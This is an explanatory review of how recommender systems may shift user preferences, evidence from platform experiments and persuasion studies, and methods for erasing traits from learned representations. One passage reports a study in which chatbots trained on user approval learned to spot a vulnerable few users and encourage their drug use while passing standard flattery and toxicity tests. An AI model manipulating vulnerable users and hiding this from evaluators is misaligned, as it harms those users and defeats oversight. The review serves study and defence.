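Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Suppose the reward is minutes watched in a month. What people see this week affects what they like next week, and some tastes lead to more viewing than others, perhaps because there is more material to satisfy them. A system can therefore get more reward by moving people towards those tastes than by serving the tastes they already have. Training reinforces whatever increases the reward, so it can produce this behaviour even if no engineer intended it.

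The user model matters because the same push can make some people watch more and others watch less. In an invented example, each viewer watches 10 minutes a day of videos they already like, which adds up to 300 minutes over a 30-day month. If the system pushes a more absorbing kind of video, every viewer watches only 6 minutes a day for the first five days. One viewer in ten then acquires a taste for it and watches 14 minutes a day for the other 25 days, for a monthly total of 380 minutes. The others go back to 10 minutes a day, for a total of 280.

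A system trained to maximise the minutes watched today would not push these videos. Pushing them to everyone would lower the average over a month to 290 minutes. But a system that can tell which viewers will acquire the taste can raise that average to 308 by pushing the videos only to them.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with an incentive to influence people may lack the data, training or capacity to act on it. The incentive is stronger when a system optimises over a long horizon, since addiction, for example, takes more than one step to develop, but systems that optimise for the short term can also shift people's tastes.

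### Estimating the shift before deployment

The main formal treatment is by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They aimed to let companies predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers **u**ₜ and an item as a list **x**, and model the user's engagement with the item as the dot product **u**ₜ·**x**.

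Nobody can observe a user's current preferences, **u**ₜ, so a network learns to estimate them from records of what people were offered and what they chose. Given a user's history, the network outputs an estimate of **u**ₜ. A fixed formula, called the choice model, turns that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match users' real choices. To test a new recommender, the company has it generate a list, predicts the user's choice with the network and choice model, adds both the list and the choice to the history, and repeats.

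The harder problem is to say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining this directly. They name some "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be very harmful, and flag any recommender that takes people far from them. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's starting preferences. Another, which they call the natural shift, is whatever change would occur if the recommendations were random. The distance from a safe shift is

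*D* = Σₜ E[ **x**ₜ·**u**ₜ − **x**ₜ·**u**ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

where **x**ₜ is the item the user chose and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose that someone started with preferences (1, 0), now has preferences (0.6, 0.8), and picks an item at (0.6, 0.8). Engagement is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0, but by their starting preferences the same item would have scored only 0.6. The difference of 0.4 counts towards *D*. The penalty works by rewarding a recommender for items that score well by all three sets of preferences:

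**x**ₜ·**u**ₜ + *ν*₁ **x**ₜ·**u**₀ + *ν*₂ **x**ₜ·**u**ₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ

The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set how much the starting and natural preferences count. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All the users started near the same point. Users in two regions of the circle chose more consistently, which made them easier to engage. The table gives the average total scores.

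| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender gained 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by recommending items that users would have found worthless under their initial preferences. It had shifted nearly everyone's preferences to one part of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Adding the penalty largely stopped the long-run recommender from doing this, but reduced its engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

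These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and no company could experiment so freely on real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-run recommenders entirely inside the learned model of users. When they tested these on the simulated users, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the learned model was good enough to train on. It was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. Its estimate of the sum for the unpenalised long-run recommender in the table was 8.91 instead of 6.33, which made that recommender look better than it was, though still worse than the penalised one.

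The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect and limit manipulation where it exists, but not that real recommenders manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a recommender would do better by shifting users' preferences, and they designed the users to drift towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. The method also depends on a reasonable model of how users choose, which is harder to build for real people.

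### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reply that no penalty of this kind can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a recipe app that gradually changed his taste, but the penalty would discourage the app from doing so. Someone else may enjoy a show and wish they didn't. The penalty would not discourage a system from continuing to recommend the show, because the person's preference would stay the same.

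They are right that choices alone can't settle this, since a person who is glad to have a taste and a person who regrets it may leave identical logs. They propose asking people, for example by showing users what the system thinks they like and letting them disown it, but concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences too. The safe-shift method is still useful as a warning, which is roughly how Carroll and colleagues present it, but someone then has to ask the users.

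Asking users what they ideally want seems workable. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 study, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after the ones based on their ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

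### Tests on real platforms

There is now good evidence that a feed can change what people think. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X in which turning on the algorithmic feed made political opinions more conservative. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) adds that the experiment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and that turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, so the change outlasted the feed that caused it. But a feed could have this effect just by picking posts likely to get a response, even if training had not rewarded it for changing anyone's mind.

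A well-meant change to a recommender can also give it information that works against the change's purpose. In an experiment reported by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a short-video platform showed randomly chosen users clips between one and five in the morning of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase persisted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that users' responses to the clips gave the recommender evidence that they liked celebrity videos, which it had been showing too rarely, so it showed them more.

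On their account, the system discovered an existing taste rather than creating one. Ashton and Franklin warn that this is hard to confirm from logs alone, because a recommender that learns about its users can produce the same record as one that changes them. In either case, the system did not take into account any wish the users may have had to sleep.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison between a feed and its users' values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, surveyed them on 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values each post expressed, then worked out which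 values made a post from an account the person followed more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed.

They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking of those values in the posts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Posts from the accounts people followed agreed moderately with their values (0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted went slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was just above zero. The evidence that the algorithm promotes posts that go against people's values is therefore fairly solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

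Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain it. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values well. Among Democrats, the posts they replied to did not (−0.07), presumably because people reply to argue. Published code for the ranking system gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose that a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a friend's post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, and a 1 per cent chance of each for a post that infuriates them. These chances are invented, but with that weight the scores are

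friend's post: 5 + 27 × 0.2 = 10.4

infuriating post: 1 + 27 × 1 = 28

The infuriating post ranks first by a wide margin. The system needs only a record of which accounts and topics this person has replied to before to predict the reply. It doesn't need to represent anger or values, so removing every psychological trait from the model wouldn't change the ranking.

This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. They had only 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies if that percentage refers to the same 961 acts.

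Other work supports parts of it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, surveyed users and found that they slightly preferred the posts chosen by the engagement algorithm to those in a chronological feed, but were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20 per cent, compared with a neutral one. People with extreme views engage more actively, which pushes the posts they like up the list for everyone else.

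### Does knowing someone's psychology help to persuade them?

If a feed can work against people without a psychological model, the model adds danger only as far as it adds persuasive power. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by the pages they had liked. People who liked the series *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted.

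In two campaigns, people saw an ad written for either their own end of a personality scale or the opposite end. The campaign for a puzzle game had an entirely introverted audience and compared a calm ad with the company's usual excitable one.

| Product and trait | People reached | Bought or installed after the matching ad (%) | After the other ad (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, extraversion | 3,129,993 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 1.54 |
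| Crossword app, openness | 84,176 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game, introversion | 534,250 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

The effects are large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. Matching the beauty ads to personality added about five purchases per 100,000 people reached and made no difference to how many clicked. Matz and colleagues note that they used only one Like per person, so a platform with someone's whole history could probably have a larger effect.

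Facebook's delivery model affected who within each audience saw each ad, so the campaigns were not clean experiments. *The A-B Test Deception* warns that comparisons between ads delivered this way can mislead. Eckles and colleagues raised this problem with the personality study. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that the problem could threaten such studies but argue that it is unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

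The crossword figures give some reason for concern. Delivery was far from even in the audience low in openness, where the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. The whole effect also came from that audience. Among people high in openness, the mismatched ad did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

Later experiments avoid the delivery problem by showing messages to participants directly, but they mostly measure opinions about the messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports a test of iPhone ads written by a language model. People one standard deviation higher in extraversion would pay about $33 more for the phone after seeing the ad aimed at extraverts. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant.

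*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read appeals tailored to their age, gender, politics and religiosity, then divided a real bonus of only ten cents between themselves and six charities. These traits are mostly demographic and social, not psychological. Correct tailoring helped in one experiment. In the other, the only effect was that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse.

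Knowing a person's passing state of mind may help a system influence them more than knowing their lasting traits. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half the conversations, at first without the participants' knowledge. While this was hidden, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements than when it didn't. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without.

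That is a big effect for a small study. But Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and they removed both together. The instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and people may find a more assertive opponent more convincing.

On this evidence, knowing someone's personality gives a modest advantage on average, and sometimes none. Wei and colleagues cite large studies in which tailored messages added little to a strong generic one, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most work on AI persuasion uses the same message for everyone, so the value of tailoring remains uncertain. An average is the wrong figure for judging harm, though, because a system could treat most people well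 and a few very badly.

### Changing the trait and watching the treatment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, of whom as few as 2 per cent would approve of harmful advice. The chatbots learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and to encourage their harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Comparing a trained model's replies to two users who differed only in character traits exposed the behaviour.

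A deployer can do the same with a narrow system by holding a person's behaviour history fixed and changing the encoded trait. The film service that encodes poor sleep is again the example, with invented figures.

The tester first writes down the trait, the treatment to watch and the smallest change that matters. Here the treatment is the share of after-midnight suggestions that are long series. The tester must also decide who counts as vulnerable. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) proposes that everyone is somewhat vulnerable and that traits, circumstances and relationships add further layers. A bad sleeper who has just lost a job may react differently from one who hasn't, so the tester should examine such combinations separately.

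Next, the tester finds the direction for poor sleep by comparing volunteers with similar viewing histories, then replays saved requests while changing only that trait, lowering it for bad sleepers and raising it for good ones. Suppose long series normally make up 42 per cent of bad sleepers' recommendations, but 30 per cent when the trait is lowered, while equally large changes in random directions move the share by at most two percentage points. The system would then be treating bad sleepers differently because of the trait.

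This doesn't show whether the treatment is bad for them. To find out, the service needs a live trial in which it lowers the trait at every request for a random half of the consenting bad sleepers. Raising it for real users would be hard to justify. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) shows the scale available to a large company. It describes a Netflix test that altered the mix of recommendations for five weeks, with about a million users in each group. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, each group would contain about 20,000 of them. The trial should also continue for some weeks after the recommender has retrained, because much of the sleep-reminder campaign's effect came through retraining.

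The result counts as exploitation if using the trait increases what the company is paid for and leaves vulnerable users worse off by a standard they accept themselves. In the example, lowering the trait would make bad sleepers watch less, sleep more and be more likely to say that the evening went as they wanted. It would be ordinary personalisation if the system used the trait to offer them shorter films and lowering it made them less satisfied. If using the trait makes them watch more but leaves them no worse off by any measure, the tester should report influence without evidence of harm.

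Nobody has to prove that the company or the system intended the result. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* agrees, but holds that targeting a weakness is not manipulative if people can become conscious of it. A deployer should be wary of relying on that exception. In experiments reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, political ads matched to people's openness kept their advantage despite a warning.

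Even if altering the trait changes nothing, the system may still harm vulnerable people by responding to their behaviour alone, as a feed that counts replies can. The tester should therefore also compare outcomes for vulnerable users and other users under the ordinary system and under a version that ignores the behaviour in question, such as viewing after midnight.

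## Removing or limiting what a system learns

A deployer who finds that a system encodes a trait it does not need can act at several points, from before the system receives any data to after it is deployed. Most of the research concerns demographic traits, especially gender. None of the experiments described below tried to remove information about personality or mood.

### Limits that come before removal

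The simplest step is to collect less data. A model that never receives a date of birth can't copy it, but the remaining data may still reveal the person's age. The health records used by Song and Shmatikov contained no ages, yet a probe could still predict patients' age bands from the model much more accurately than guessing. Cutting people's behavioural histories goes further, but the studies of data minimisation found that this can reduce accuracy for some users much more than the average suggests.

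Keeping computation on the user's device limits who receives the information, but it doesn't limit what the model learns. In one common arrangement, the first layers of a model run on the phone, which sends only their output, a representation, to the company. Song and Shmatikov used probes to read traits from such representations, so splitting a model protects little by itself. In federated learning, each device trains on its own user's data and shares only updates to the model. *FedAU2* (2025) notes that this can't prevent attribute inference in recommenders either, because federated recommenders also encode traits in user embeddings. If the phone did all the computing and never released the embedding, the company couldn't see the embedding, but it also couldn't test it.

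A company can also add random noise to the embeddings, an approach usually called differential privacy. The noise does not target a single trait, and it often makes recommendations much worse. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on three kinds of recommender. On average, the method cut a probe's accuracy by 13 per cent and ranking quality by 48 per cent. Ranking quality measures how near the top of the list a recommender places the items people chose.

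Changing the objective should work best for traits that a system learned because they help with its task. In the invented example of the film service, information about sleep helped predict minutes watched much more than ratings, so training a recommender on ratings would reward encoding it less. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies trained the same recommender on two objectives and compared what it encoded. The drawback is commercial, because the company would give up some viewing time. A new objective may also do little about by-products that training never rewarded, such as race in a gender classifier.

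A more general change is to penalise the model for keeping information about its input. With *X* for the input, *Z* for the representation and *Y* for the correct answer, training then tries to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *βI*(*Z*; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to name a trait or label anyone. When Song and Shmatikov raised *β*, in models that also had the trait-specific penalty described below, traits became harder to read, but some models stopped learning their task.

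### Removing a trait during training

Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to read the trait while the model is learning. The model itself has an encoder *E*, which turns the input into *Z*, and a classifier *C*, which predicts *Y* from *Z*. The added network, the adversary *D*, predicts the trait *S* from *Z*. The formula is

min over *E* and *C*, max over *D*, of the average of [ *γ* log *p*(*S* | *Z*) − log *p*(*Y* | *Z*) ]

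where *p*(*S* | *Z*) is the probability that the adversary gives to the person's true trait, *p*(*Y* | *Z*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, and *γ* sets how much hiding the trait matters. Training adjusts the adversary to make the bracket as large as possible, and the encoder and classifier to make it as small as possible.

Suppose *γ* is 1, the adversary gives the true race a probability of 0.9, and the classifier gives the right gender a probability of 0.8. The bracket is then −0.105 + 0.223 = 0.118. If a change to the encoder lowers these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.75, the bracket becomes −0.693 + 0.288 = −0.405. Training favours the change because it lowers the bracket, even though the classifier has become slightly worse.

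The other main approach adds a penalty for the trait to the formula given earlier:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *βI*(*Z*; *X*) − *λI*(*Z*; *S*)

Nobody can compute the last term exactly, so Song and Shmatikov used an approximation. It gives another network both *Z* and the trait, and trains that network and the one that produces *Z* to rebuild the input. Because the added network already has the trait, storing it in *Z* as well brings no benefit.

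The table gives the results of both methods, all as percentages of correct answers. The last column gives accuracy on the task without removal, with adversarial training, and with the information penalty.

| Trait (data) | Commonest answer | No removal | Adversarial | Information penalty | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band (health records) | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 | 84.3 / 80.2 / 82.6 |
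| Race (faces) | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 90.4 / 90.2 / 88.2 |
| Identity (faces) | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 | 98.8 / 97.9 / 97.7 |
| Type of scene (photographs) | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 91.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 |
| Author (tweets) | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not tested | 76.2 / 58.0 / – |
| Author (Yelp reviews) | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | not tested | 57.8 / 56.8 / – |
| Same photo (albums) | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 77.3 / 52.0 / 29.6 |

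Adversarial training and the information penalty both reduced accuracy at inferring race from 62.2 to about 53 per cent, still well above the 42.5 per cent from guessing. In a second attack, Song and Shmatikov trained a new model to recognise race from raw inputs, then trained a small network to convert the censored representations into something like that model's features. A probe on the converted representations inferred race correctly 59.4 per cent of the time after adversarial training, recovering about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but only 54.3 per cent of the time after the information penalty.

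On face identity, the second attack reached 40.4 per cent against adversarial training, more than the first attack reached with no removal. The first attack was evidently not the strongest available, so the scores in the "no removal" column are probably too low as well. A fair comparison would apply the same strong attack before and after removal.

The evidence supports the conclusion that removal works for some combinations of task and trait and fails for others. Song and Shmatikov draw a stronger conclusion, that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks and censoring can't prevent it, but their results for scenes fit this badly. The information penalty reduced accuracy at naming the type of scene almost to the level of guessing, for a loss of 1.6 points on the task, and the second attack raised it only from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent. Because the types were equally common, knowing only the task's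 own answer, whether a picture showed an indoor or an outdoor scene, was enough to double the score from guessing, to about 2.7 per cent. The penalty had therefore removed almost everything that the representation revealed beyond that answer.

Increasing the strength did not fix the failures. A higher *γ* damaged the face and tweet classifiers and barely hid identity. It also made race and review authorship easier to infer. A higher *λ* stopped three of the models from learning their tasks and did not hide the trait any better.

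Which layer the method censors also matters. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the upper layers of a gender classifier, others could still build a face recogniser from its lower layers. Lightly censoring the lowest layer prevented most of this and lowered accuracy on gender by 1.7 points. Doubling the strength of the censoring reduced accuracy by 45 points, which left the classifier no better than guessing.

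### Erasing a trait from finished representations

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a deployer may prefer to edit its representations afterwards. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with a fixed formula. It needs a labelled sample but no further training. According to *LEACE* (2023), the edited version of a representation **x** is

*r*(**x**) = **x** − *W*⁺*PW*(**x** − **μ**)

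where **μ** is the average representation. The matrix *W* rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, *P* keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose that after rescaling, bad sleepers average (1, 0) and good sleepers average (−1, 0). The formula then removes the first number from everyone's representation and leaves the second alone.

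LEACE gives every group the same average representation while changing the representations as little as possible. Equal averages are provably both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting a user's group better than a constant guess. If a recommender scores films by multiplying user and film embeddings, equalizing the average user embeddings also gives each film the same average predicted score in every group.

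But two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the embedding tracks late-night viewing. Good sleepers all score 0, half of the bad sleepers score 2, and the other half score −2 because they gave up screens. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a linear probe can't use this number to tell who sleeps badly. But a classifier that checks whether the number is far from 0 classifies everyone correctly.

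Real representations contain many such patterns. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports tests of LEACE on photographs of faces, with four image models and 85 pairs of task and trait. The tests used a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance. A linear probe trained and tested on the sample used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new people, fresh linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55, because the averages were no longer quite equal. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. The guarantee therefore covers very little beyond linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser.

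How much linear erasure reduces performance also depends on the model that uses the erased data. In the same paper's tests on chest X-rays, erasing information about whether a chest tube was present lowered a neural network's score for detecting a collapsed lung by only 0.021, about an eighth of the drop for a linear classifier. Linear erasure may reduce performance more in a recommender that simply multiplies embeddings than in one that passes them through further layers.

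Newer methods try to stop nonlinear probes too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several earlier methods on text representations. Even after the best of them was applied, probes could predict gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that of always guessing the larger group. The paper's own method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the representations to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the trait and the representation are statistically independent. After this treatment, the best of several nonlinear probes did about as well as guessing.

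Obliviator hid the race of people who wrote tweets with little loss of accuracy in judging the tweets' sentiment, provided that it could use the sentiment labels. Without labels for the task, the loss was greater. It also did worse when the labelled sample misrepresented how trait and task were related, which is likely if a company relies on volunteers. The results are encouraging, but they show only that particular probes failed, and others might still succeed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited.

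### Attribute unlearning in recommenders

Researchers who study recommender systems use the term "attribute unlearning" for removing a trait that a system has learned about a user. The term distinguishes this from deleting the user's records, which does not help here because the trait was never in them.

Yu and colleagues credit *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) with the first such method. Ganhör and colleagues used a recommender with an encoder that compresses each person's history into a short representation, which the recommender uses to predict what the person will choose. They attached an adversary trained to predict gender from that representation. At each training step, a component called a gradient reversal layer takes the change to the representation that would help the adversary and reverses it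 before it reaches the encoder.

On film data, the balanced accuracy of a fresh attacker (a probe trained after removal to find what is left) fell from 70.7 to 57.2 per cent, where chance is 50. Ranking quality fell from 0.621 to 0.593. Most of that loss seems to have come from the length of training, because the ordinary recommender scored 0.591 when trained for equally long. The accuracy of the adversary used in training fell to nearly 50 per cent, but fresh attackers consistently did better, so judging by that adversary alone would overestimate how much was removed.

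Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, gave the same design a separate adversary for each trait. Removing either gender or age alone barely changed how well an attacker could infer the other (for gender, 69.3 per cent, down from 69.8). Removing both together worked about as well for each trait as removing that trait alone, and ranking quality fell from 0.627 to about 0.61.

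Adversarial training has to run alongside the recommender's own training, which takes a long time. Later methods change the finished user embeddings instead. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, reran two methods their team had published in 2023. One makes the overall distribution of embeddings the same for men and women, and the other compares users individually. Both are also designed to preserve recommendation quality. For one recommender trained on a million film ratings, matching the distributions took 27 seconds, compared with almost two hours for adversarial training.

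The two methods gave very different results when Li and colleagues tested them with a second kind of attacker. On a smaller film dataset, the individual method reduced a neural network's accuracy at guessing gender from 66 to 50 per cent, which on its own would suggest complete removal, but it raised the accuracy of an attacker built from many decision trees from 65 to 99 per cent. Li and colleagues offer no explanation, but the procedure presumably moved men's and women's embeddings in slightly different ways, leaving a pattern that decision trees pick up easily.

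LEGO, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, handles several traits at once. It makes one copy of the user embeddings for each trait and adjusts that copy to reduce an estimate of the mutual information between the two, without letting it move further than a distance *ε* from the original. It then averages the copies:

**U** = *α*₁**U**₁ + *α*₂**U**₂ + … + *α*ₖ**U**ₖ

where **U**₁ is the copy without the first trait, and so on. The weights *α* add up to 1, and training chooses them to minimise the information about all the traits together. If a deployer later wants to remove another trait, it needs only one new copy and new weights.

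In this design, a copy with gender removed may still contain age, so the average may contain some of both. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the result can be than removing all the traits in one step. But the limit grows with the number of traits and the size of the original embeddings, so it doesn't show that any trait has been removed.

The next table shows results on the same set of a million film ratings. The studies used different recommenders and measures of ranking quality, so only the changes within a row are informative.

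| Method | Trait | Attacker before (% right) | Attacker after (% right) | Chance (%) | Ranking quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Ganhör and colleagues) | Gender | 70.7 | 57.2 | 50 | 0.621, 0.593 |
| Adversarial, two traits (Escobedo and colleagues) | Gender | 69.8 | 57.1 | 50 | 0.627, 0.612 |
| Matching distributions (Li and colleagues) | Gender, neural network | 75.7 | 42.3 | 50 | 0.424, 0.411 |
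| The same | Gender, decision trees | 71.7 | 48.4 | 50 | the same |
| Comparing individuals (Li and colleagues) | Gender, neural network | 75.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 0.424, 0.367 |
| The same | Gender, decision trees | 71.7 | 100.0 | 50 | the same |
| LEGO (Yu and colleagues) | Gender | 71.3 | 51.2 | 50 | 0.046, 0.045 |
| The same | Average of gender, age and occupation | 48.3 | 39.0 | 29.4 | 0.046, 0.045 |

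LEGO removed information about gender almost completely, with little loss of performance. When applied to gender, age and occupation together, it removed only about half of the attacker's advantage over chance. Chance here is the average of 50 per cent for gender, 33.3 per cent for three age groups and 4.8 per cent for 21 occupations. Yu and colleagues tested LEGO only against a small neural network, much like the one LEGO uses to estimate mutual information. They chose this attacker because their earlier work had found it the strongest, but the rerun by Li and colleagues shows that this choice can be badly misleading.

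Some of the scores are below chance, which Li and colleagues count as better removal. But an attacker that is reliably wrong still reveals information, because anyone can reverse its answers. A score of 42 per cent may also be an artefact of fitting the removal to the same users it is later tested on, which is a reason to repeat the test on new users.

Yu and colleagues included data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where the traits were two anonymous user features. The first had eight possible values, so a random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Before any removal, an attacker identified it only 13 to 15 per cent of the time. There was almost nothing to remove, so the film results may not carry over to video feeds.

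### Restricting who can read the representations

A company can also leave the model as it is and control access to the embeddings, for example by keeping them on a restricted server and binding partners by contract. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* recommends such controls, or nonlinear erasure, wherever nonlinear attackers are a realistic threat. Access controls don't reduce recommendation quality, but they also don't stop the system from using the trait, and they make it harder for outsiders to check whether it does.

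Recommendation lists can reveal a trait even when nobody outside the company can see an embedding. Mixing in random films, as Hayder did, partly hides the trait but lowers the quality of the lists. With half of each ten-film list replaced, the MovieLens lists kept 77 per cent of their original quality by the recommender's own scores. The Yahoo Movies lists kept only 68 per cent, and accuracy at inferring gender fell only from 71 to 68 per cent. Replacing seven of the ten films in the Yahoo lists reduced accuracy only to 66 per cent. A method that chose its replacements to hide gender might do better than random replacement.

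### Naming the trait, and traits that travel together

Methods that remove information about a specific trait need someone to name the trait and label people with it. Song and Shmatikov point out that they could not have censored race in their classifiers trained on faces of a single race, because the adversary would have had no racial differences to learn from. A company that wants to remove information about mood would first have to ask some users about their mood, even if it is trying to collect less data.

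The labelled data also has to include enough examples of rare combinations. In the chest X-ray tests, the version of LEACE that works separately within each diagnosis had only about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, for representations of 768 numbers each. Its guarantee held only roughly on new patients.

Removing one trait may leave another that reveals much the same thing. After LEGO removed occupation from one film recommender, an attacker could guess a user's occupation no better than chance, but could still infer gender with 70.7 per cent accuracy, down from 71.3. Removing gender made occupation slightly harder to infer, with accuracy falling from 11.4 to 9.4 per cent. A deployer worried about pregnancy would therefore also have to look at recent parenthood, house moves and other traits that tend to accompany it.

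LEGO edits a stored table of embeddings, which suits stable traits better than temporary states such as fatigue. When a system computes a representation afresh at every request, the edit has to be a rule that works on new inputs, as in LEACE. The company also has to repeat and retest any edit made after training each time it retrains the recommender.

### How to verify removal

The test should use people whose data played no part in the removal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* does this well by splitting the data by person into three parts, so that all pictures of the same face stay in one part. The first part is used to fit the eraser, the second to train the attackers, and the third to test them. If the eraser and the attackers shared data, a probe would again score exactly 0.5 and give false reassurance.

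After the removal, the tester freezes the model and trains new attackers on its representations. These should include at least a linear probe, a neural network and a set of decision trees, and the tester should judge the removal by the most successful one. The tester should also try Song and Shmatikov's second attack, and run every attack on the original representations too. Without that comparison, the tester would not notice if the removal had made the trait easier to read. This happened with decision trees in the film data, and in the X-ray tests, where a method designed for medical images made the chest tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

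A score across all users can hide information that erasure left behind. After LEACE had erased information about chest tubes, the best attacker still scored 0.771 on the ranking measure among patients with the same diagnosis, where knowing the diagnosis can't help. The attacker's score across all patients, 0.804, didn't show this. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung, so knowing the diagnosis alone would have given 0.886. A tester should therefore compare users who have the same answer to the task, as well as all users together. Repeating the attack with shuffled trait labels shows how far above 0.5 a score can rise by chance.

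After testing the representation that the deployer edited, the tester should try the attackers on the model's other layers, its recommendation lists and any related traits. If they all fail, the tester can report that these attackers found nothing, and should say how many people's data they were trained on, since a company with millions of users could train a better attacker.

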